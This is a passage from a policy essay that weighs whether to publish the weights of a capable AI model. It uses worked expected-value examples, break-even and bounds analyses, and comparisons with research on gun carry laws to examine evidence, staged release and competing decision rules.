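The competitor's report of harm is weaker evidence than the disinterested tester's, but it still raises the probability from 50% to 71%. Its report of no harm is stronger evidence, because it goes against the competitor's interest. The reverse holds for a developer that tests its own open model. If its bias is equally strong, its report of no harm should lower the probability only to 29%.

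People sometimes make statements that go against their own interests. American officials had accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of distillation, or training a model on another model's answers. The accusation suited American laboratories, but Dean Ball of OpenAI wrote that distillation could not explain how well Moonshot's Kimi K3 performed.

### Four questions for a reader

1. Did the researchers fix the comparison in advance? Hong and colleagues did for the main result of the Active Site trial, but not for their pooled estimate, which uses a method they chose afterwards.

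2. Are the data and code available? Plassmann and Whitley's paper passes on data, which is how their opponents could find the mistakes. A survey that Lott said he had carried out in 1997 fails. He cited it as showing that 98% of people who use a gun defensively need only brandish it, but could not produce the data, which he said he had lost in a computer crash.

3. Has someone with the opposite interest reproduced the result? The estimate that carry laws increase violent crime does not fully pass, despite RAND's high rating, because Moody and Marvell could not reproduce it. For GLM-5.3, Anthropic's tests support Z.ai's statement that the model is very good at security work. But a high score helps Z.ai attract users and helps Anthropic argue that the release was dangerous, so on this point their interests are not opposed. Anthropic's finding that the model's safeguards were weak would be more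 convincing if a supporter of open models, such as Hugging Face, repeated the test and agreed.

4. Do the researchers publish null results? Tomislav Kovandzic and Thomas Marvell did. They compared the number of carry permits with violent crime in 58 Florida counties from 1980 to 2000, and reported little evidence of an effect in either direction. The Active Site trial passes as well, since its main result was null. If a developer publishes only some of its tests, a reader can't tell how many others found nothing.

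A study can pass all four checks and still be wrong. For example, the surveys that agreed on millions of defensive gun uses may all share the same error.

### Remedies that people have tried

Preregistration means publishing a study's plan before seeing the results. Without it, the Active Site researchers could have presented the significant result they found among regular attenders as their main finding. Preregistration did not stop them from choosing an endpoint that too few people reached. It is also less useful for studying past carry laws, because researchers have already seen the crime figures. They could still register a plan now for analysing future crime in the states that had to loosen their rules after 2022.

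Independent government testing has corrected at least one company's account of its own model. Using an unpublished test, CAISI ranked GLM-5.2's coding ability much lower than Z.ai had. AISI and CAISI also reached similar estimates of the model's security skills. These results are good evidence about capability, but neither institute measured how much harm the model caused or prevented.

The nearest equivalent in the gun dispute was the National Research Council's committee. It reran Lott's analysis with his data, but the dispute continued.

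Joint studies by opposing sides could go further, because each side would have to accept the method before seeing the result. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* is a limited example. Its authors include people from Hugging Face, which depends on open models, and from the Center for AI Safety and AISI, which study the risks. They agreed on a list of 16 unsolved technical problems, but did not try to estimate whether open releases do net good.

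In the gun dispute, McDowall and colleagues came close to a joint study by asking the same people both camps' survey questions. For a similar test of GLM-5.3, Anthropic and Z.ai could both help choose the tasks and commit in advance to publishing the results, and an outside laboratory could run the test.

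## Combining the estimates into a decision

An analyst with good evidence on each input still has to combine them, and the answer may depend most on a number that nobody can measure.

### A worked estimate

A developer is about to publish the weights of a model that finds and exploits software flaws. An equally capable open model would otherwise appear five months later, so the release brings the capability forward by five months and makes no difference after that. The other inputs, all invented, are as follows.

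| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Harm prevented each month | $400 million |
| Ordinary harm caused each month | $300 million |
| Added chance of a catastrophe each month | 0.002% |
| Damage from a catastrophe | $10 trillion |

The expected catastrophic loss is 0.00002 × $10 trillion = $200 million a month. The net effect of the release is therefore

5 × ($400 million − $300 million − $200 million) = −$500 million.

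The release does net harm in expectation, but it will almost certainly look like a success. The chance of a catastrophe over the five months is about 1 in 10,000. Otherwise, the release prevents $500 million more harm than it causes. A good outcome would therefore be very weak evidence against the estimate.

The next step is to calculate how much each input would have to change, with the others held fixed, for the net effect to reach zero.

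| Input | Value used | Value at which the net effect is zero |
|---|---|---|
| Harm prevented each month | $400 million | $500 million |
| Ordinary harm caused each month | $300 million | $200 million |
| Chance of a catastrophe each month | 0.002% | 0.001% |
| Damage from a catastrophe | $10 trillion | $5 trillion |

These break-even values show which disagreements matter. Two people who put the monthly chance of a catastrophe at 0.002% and 0.005% don't need to settle their difference, because the release is harmful on either estimate. Someone who puts it at 0.0005% reaches the opposite conclusion. Changing the estimate of harm prevented by only a quarter would reverse the result, but the estimated chance of a catastrophe could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

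The length of the head start changes the size of the result but not its sign. A two-month head start gives −$200 million and a ten-month one gives −$1 billion. With these inputs, measuring the capability lag more accurately would not change the conclusion about whether the release does net good.

### When defenders can prepare

That changes if the monthly figures vary over time. Suppose the developer has warned defenders about the model, and they are strengthening their systems whether or not the weights are released. The ordinary harm the model would cause falls by $60 million each month, while the other inputs stay the same.

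| $ million | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Month 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary harm caused | 300 | 240 | 180 | 120 | 60 |
| Net effect that month | −100 | −40 | +20 | +80 | +140 |
| Running total | −100 | −140 | −120 | −40 | +100 |

Whether immediate release does net harm or good now depends on the length of the head start. It does net harm if an equivalent model would have appeared after four months, and net good if it would have taken five. The developer can do better by publishing at the start of month 3, which avoids the two harmful months. In the five-month case, this leaves a net benefit of 20 + 80 + 140 = $240 million, compared with $100 million for immediate release.

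This result depends on why the harm falls. If defenders start to prepare only once attackers have such a model, waiting only delays the harm. Whichever model comes out first then causes $900 million of ordinary harm over its first five months and, we assume, none afterwards. The release brings that $900 million forward without adding to it. It still prevents 5 × $400 million = $2 billion of harm and adds $1 billion of expected catastrophic loss, so the net effect is +$1 billion. An analyst who expects harm to fall over time therefore needs evidence on whether defenders respond to warnings or only to attacks.

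### Where the chance of a catastrophe comes from

The 0.002% cannot be estimated from any record of past attacks. If *n* months pass without a catastrophe, that shows only that the monthly chance is probably below 3 ÷ *n*, by the rule used earlier for trials in which nobody succeeds. Showing that it is below 0.001% would take 300,000 months, or 25,000 years.

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* cites the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told a Canadian parliamentary hearing in February 2026 that capability tests can reveal danger but cannot establish that a model is safe. That same month, after extensive testing, Anthropic said it could not confidently rule out that its closed model Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction.

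Analysts therefore have to build the estimate from parts or ask forecasters, and the chance that they have overlooked something may be larger than the estimate itself. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that an analyst has missed a route to catastrophe, and that this route would carry a 5% chance each month. This possibility adds 0.001 × 5% = 0.005% to the monthly risk, more than twice the original estimate.

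*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) estimates the expected harm from each type of cyberattack with and without AI, much as in the earlier formula for turning uplift into harm. It then multiplies the difference by a factor for how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for a public service, less for restricted access, and possibly more for open weights. If a public service would add $2 billion of harm a year and the factor for open weights were 1.5, an open-weight release would add $3 billion a year.

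Anterola and colleagues describe their inputs as illustrative assumptions and say that the release factors have the weakest support. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. That range is $900 billion wide, which is 1,800 times the $500 million net effect in the worked example, so nobody could detect the effect of one such release in worldwide damage figures. Their formula also leaves out the harm that a release prevents.

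An estimate should also define "catastrophe". California and New York laws on advanced AI use the term for risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. A $1 billion loss is one ten-thousandth of the $10 trillion assumed here, and much more likely.

### Bounds on the effect of carry laws

When the inputs are this uncertain, a range conveys the uncertainty better than a single number. In *How Do Right-to-Carry Laws Affect Crime Rates?*, Manski and Pepper (2018) calculate such ranges using "bounded-variation assumptions", which limit how much crime could have differed between times and places.

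| Violent crimes per 100,000 people | Before the law | After the law |
|---|---|---|
| Adopting state | 500 | 450 |
| Comparison state | 600 | 530 |

The same data give different estimates of the law's effect, depending on what we assume the adopting state's crime rate would have been without the law. The actual rate after the law passed was 450 crimes per 100,000 people. If the rate would otherwise have stayed at 500, the law prevented 50 crimes per 100,000 people. If it would have matched the comparison state's rate of 530, the law prevented 80. If it would have fallen by 70, as it did in the comparison state, it would have been 430, and the law caused 20.

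Each of these assumptions requires two quantities to be exactly equal, while a bounded-variation assumption lets them differ by up to a stated amount. If the two states' trends could have differed by up to 10 crimes per 100,000 people, the missing number lies between 420 and 440, and the law caused between 10 and 30 crimes per 100,000. Allowing a larger difference widens both ranges.

| Largest allowed difference in trends | Effect of the law per 100,000 people |
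|---|---|
| 0 | +20 |
| 10 | +10 to +30 |
| 20 | 0 to +40 |
| 50 | −30 to +70 |
| 100 | −80 to +120 |

A researcher can conclude that the law raised crime only by assuming that the two states' trends would have differed by less than 20 without the law. The years before the law help in judging what limit is reasonable. If the trends often differed by 40 when neither state had such a law, a limit of 10 is hard to defend.

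Combining assumptions can narrow the range again. Suppose the trends could have differed by up to 50, and crime in the adopting state could have moved by up to 60 from its earlier level. The first assumption puts the missing number between 380 and 480, and the second puts it between 440 and 560. If both hold, the number is between 440 and 480, and the effect is between −30 and +10. If the two ranges did not overlap, at least one assumption would have to be wrong.

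Manski and Pepper applied this method to violent and property crime in Virginia, which adopted a right-to-carry law, and in Maryland and Illinois, which had none in the years they studied. Under the assumptions they thought worth considering, the law increased some crimes and reduced others, and for some crimes the effect changed over time. Their ranges come from doubt about what would have happened without the law. More data of the same kind would not remove that doubt, although it would usually shrink a confidence interval.

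Durlauf, Navarro and Rivers (2015) estimated the effect of carry laws under many plausible models. The estimates varied substantially with every kind of modelling choice they examined, so they warned against relying on any one model. They also found little support for weighting places by population, which Moody and Marvell had criticised in Donohue's work.

### Bounds on the release

An analyst can apply the same method to the invented release by relaxing the inputs one at a time.

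| Assumptions | Net effect |
|---|---|
| All inputs are exact | −$0.5 billion |
| Harm prevented and ordinary harm caused may each be 25% higher or lower | −$1.4 billion to +$0.4 billion |
| The chance of a catastrophe may also be ten times higher or lower | −$10.4 billion to +$1.3 billion |
| The head start may also last four to seven months | −$14.5 billion to +$1.8 billion |

By the second row of the table, the estimate could already be either a net harm or a net benefit. Most of the final range's width comes from the chance of a catastrophe, so better counts of ordinary attacks would narrow it only slightly. The low end combines the worst value of every input, and the table doesn't show how likely that combination is.

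The second row also treats the harm prevented and the harm caused as unrelated, although a more capable model probably increases both. An analyst may be unsure of each but fairly confident that the harm prevented exceeds the harm caused by $50 million to $150 million a month. With the chance of a catastrophe fixed at 0.002%, the net effect is between −$750 million and −$250 million, so its sign is clear. Similarly, an analyst can put bounds on how much two states' trends would have differed without knowing what either trend would have been.

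Some analysts try thousands of combinations of inputs and count how often each option comes out best. Commey did this for four release policies, varying thirteen inputs over three sets of ranges, with 2,048 combinations in each set. Every policy was best for some combinations, and how often each was best depended strongly on the ranges. So if withholding is best in 60% of scenarios, that does not mean it has a 60% chance of being the right choice, because the percentage depends on which scenarios the analyst chose.

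### What waiting is worth

Because nobody can recall published weights, waiting has a value that the expected net effect leaves out.

Suppose the 0.002% is an average of two possibilities, each with a 50% chance. In the safe case, the model adds no chance of a catastrophe, and the release does $100 million of net good a month. In the dangerous case, the monthly chance is 0.004%, and the release does $300 million of net harm a month. The developer can find out which case is true by running a one-month test.

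| $ million over five months | Safe case | Dangerous case | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights now | +500 | −1,500 | −500 |
| Never publish | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Test for a month, then publish only if safe | +400 | 0 | +200 |
| Offer a service now, withdraw it after a month if dangerous | +500 | −300 | +100 |

Publishing now is worse than never publishing, but publishing after the test is better than both. The last row assumes, unrealistically, that the service prevents and causes as much harm as open weights would. It is meant to show the value of being able to withdraw a model, which is $600 million here.

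If the test gives the right answer only 80% of the time in each case, the expected value of testing falls from $200 million to $40 million. If it is right less than 75% of the time, the developer would do better never to publish than to follow the test.

Economic models of new technology support a gradual approach. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, find that when society can learn about a technology's risks over time, it should adopt the technology gradually, typically slowly at first and then faster. If the damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, faster improvement is a reason to adopt it more slowly. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, recommend that a regulator first choose between immediate release and a restricted trial, then use the trial's results to approve or withdraw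 the system. They find that a tax on expected harm would work less well, because developers and regulators disagree about the risks and the regulator cannot observe what a developer really expects.

With open weights, all of this learning has to happen before publication. Waiting is useful only if someone learns something or prepares in the meantime. A developer that holds the weights for a month without testing them gives up a month of benefits and gains no information.

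### What waiting costs defenders

If the model is safe, the month of testing costs $100 million, because defenders go without a model that would have done more good than harm. If the developer is already about 94% sure the model is safe, this cost outweighs the value of even a perfect test.

Bengio and colleagues call policymakers' version of this problem an "evidence dilemma". Acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, and waiting for conclusive evidence can leave society exposed to serious harm.

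Delay also affects some people more than others. Commey assumes that each group excluded from a model finds an adequate substitute at a constant rate λ per year. After *t* years, the share of the group still without one is *e*^(−λ*t*), and a release would add something only for those people. Commey's baseline rates, which are assumed rather than measured, are 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders.

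After one year, 39% of the sophisticated attackers, 50% of the defenders and close to 100% of the opportunists still have no substitute. Withholding has therefore denied the capability to a larger share of the defenders than of the sophisticated attackers it was mainly meant to stop.

Whether the release does net good then depends on what each group does with the model. Suppose giving it to every defender without a substitute would prevent 10 break-ins per unit of capability, while sophisticated attackers would cause 6 and opportunists 3. Multiplying by the shares gives about 5.0 break-ins prevented (10 × 0.50) and 5.3 caused (6 × 0.39 + 3 × 1), a small net harm. If most opportunists could not afford the hardware and caused only 1, the total caused would fall to 3.3 and the release would do net good. The result here depends on the opportunists, although arguments about withholding often focus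 on hostile states.

### Three decision rules that disagree

People can agree on every outcome and probability and still make different choices. Suppose the developer now believes that the safe case has a 90% chance of being true and that no test can improve this estimate. A staged release would bring 40% of the benefit of publishing immediately and 20% of the harm.

| $ million | Safe case (90%) | Dangerous case (10%) | Expected value | Largest regret | Worst outcome |
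|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now | +500 | −1,500 | **+300** | 1,500 | −1,500 |
| Staged release | +200 | −300 | +150 | **300** | −300 |
| Withhold | 0 | 0 | 0 | 500 | **0** |

The expected-value rule favours publishing now. It suits someone who makes many such decisions and can absorb the losses, since good and bad outcomes tend to average out. It also requires defensible probabilities. Here it favours publishing if the probability of the safe case is above 80%, a staged release if it is between 60% and 80%, and withholding if it is below 60%.

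Regret is the difference between an option's outcome and the best outcome available in the same case. Withholding in the safe case misses a benefit of $500 million, so its regret there is $500 million. Minimising the largest regret favours the staged release, which is never more than $300 million worse than the best choice. The rule needs no probabilities, but removing one option can reverse its ranking of the others. If a government banned immediate publication, the largest regret from withholding would fall from $500 million to $200 million, because the best remaining outcome in the safe case would be a benefit of $200 million. The rule would then favour withholding over the staged release, although neither option had changed.

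Under a precautionary rule, the developer chooses the option with the least bad worst outcome, which is withholding. This is easiest to defend when society could not recover from the worst outcome. But the rule leads to withholding however unlikely the dangerous case is, and it ignores the benefits of publishing. Assigning withholding a value of zero also hides real losses. In the safe case, attackers do $500 million more damage than if the developer had published.

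### Judgements that no data can settle

Adding up dollars assumes that a dollar of loss matters equally whoever bears it. Suppose the $400 million of prevented harm would have fallen on banks and the $300 million of caused harm falls on small clinics. Someone who counts the clinics' losses one and a half times would put the caused harm at $450 million and conclude that the release would do net harm even with no chance of a catastrophe. Others would object to any release that benefits some people by imposing losses on others who never agreed to them.

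Liberty is similarly hard to quantify. Many supporters of carry laws consider carrying a gun a right, whatever its effect on crime. The Supreme Court based its 2022 decision on the constitutional right to bear arms and refused to weigh that right against a law's expected benefits.

Releasing models openly can also spread power. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, by Thinking Machines, an American AI company that publishes open models, warns that without strong open models a few laboratories may keep most of the expertise in training and deploying AI. Anthropic is more worried that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful models, and thinks that danger is the same whether or not anyone publishes their weights. A dollar estimate can't resolve this disagreement, but it can show what a judgement implies. Someone who accepts every input in the worked estimate and still supports the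 release must believe that its other benefits, such as less concentrated power, are worth more than $500 million.

Tiny chances of vast losses are hard to weigh. In an expected-value calculation, a 0.01% chance of losing $10 trillion counts the same as a certain loss of $1 billion. Some people would give the catastrophe more weight because society might never recover from it. Others distrust any calculation that a speculative number can dominate, since imagining a large enough disaster can justify almost any restriction. Ignoring all chances below some cut-off is also unsatisfactory, because small chances add up over many releases.

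### What each option requires

| Option | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Full release now | The benefits exceed the harm, including catastrophic losses, and the developer would learn little by waiting |
| Staged release | Each stage produces evidence about the next, and the developer is willing to stop |
| Defenders first | Chosen defenders protect their systems before attackers find a substitute or the weights come out |
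| Withholding | Attackers would not soon have the capability anyway, and defenders can manage without it |

The condition for a defenders-first release is easy to underestimate. If defenders finish their protections at an average rate of μ per year and attackers find substitutes at a rate of λ, the chance that a typical defender finishes in time during a private window of τ years is

μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − *e*^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

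With Commey's attacker rate of 0.95 and an invented average of six months for defenders to finish (μ = 2), defenders have a 35% chance of finishing in time with a three-month window and a 52% chance with a six-month window. Even an unlimited window gives them only a 68% chance, because attackers sometimes find a substitute first. With a three-month window, cutting the defenders' average to one month raises their chance from 35% to 89%. Helping defenders write and install patches faster can therefore achieve more than lengthening the window, and Glasswing's low number of completed fixes suggests this work could be much faster.

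Withholding a model does little if another developer publishes a similar one, and governments have few ways to stop that. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* notes that British and American government bodies recognise restrictions on open release as one of the strongest safeguards, but that no clear mechanism exists for deciding when to impose them. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still help, but only if governments apply them at the right points.

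### What recent frameworks recommend

Most recent proposals favour widening access in steps. Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones. A model is in the green zone if its risk would remain broadly acceptable even after users removed its safeguards. Its developer can then publish the weights. Yellow-zone models need a staged or restricted release. A model enters the red zone if it crosses a limit set in advance, and its developer should then suspend or postpone the release.

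The boundaries depend on the model's abilities, who might misuse it, where people will run it and how well society can absorb the harm. The same model could therefore be too dangerous to publish this year but acceptable next year if defences improve. Tse and colleagues set stricter limits for open-weight models than for closed ones, and ask developers to report wider uncertainty because safeguards may not survive retraining. They leave the final classification to overall judgement and don't say how much benefit would justify a given risk.

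Thinking Machines proposes more detailed stages. Selected defenders could first use the model through a monitored service, and vetted defenders could then retrain it on the company's servers. Vetted safety researchers could study its internal workings, and the public could use a monitored version before the developer released the weights. At each stage the developer would choose "the most open option the evidence supports". Thinking Machines sells hosted retraining, so it has a commercial interest in that stage, but the stage does let defenders adapt a model while the provider can still cut off access.

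*Beyond the Binary (2026)* also recommends a tiered approach, in which the degree of openness depends on demonstrated safety and the risk in context. Casper and colleagues include staged deployment among their open technical problems, and value it because developers can notice unexpected uses and change their plans while they still control the model.

Anthropic opposes a ban on open weights and wants mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. It disputes the claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. It gives the example of biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a defence would take years. A five-month delay would postpone that danger but give defenders little time to prepare. A short delay can help software defenders more, because they can sometimes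 release a patch within days.

None of these proposals states how much evidence a developer needs before moving to the next stage, and Thinking Machines lists this among its unanswered questions. A developer could set its own conditions and publish them in advance. For the invented release, it might promise to publish the weights once outside reviewers put the monthly chance of a catastrophe below 0.001%, or once an equally capable open model appears. In the second case, the head start and the estimated net effect of publishing would both be zero.
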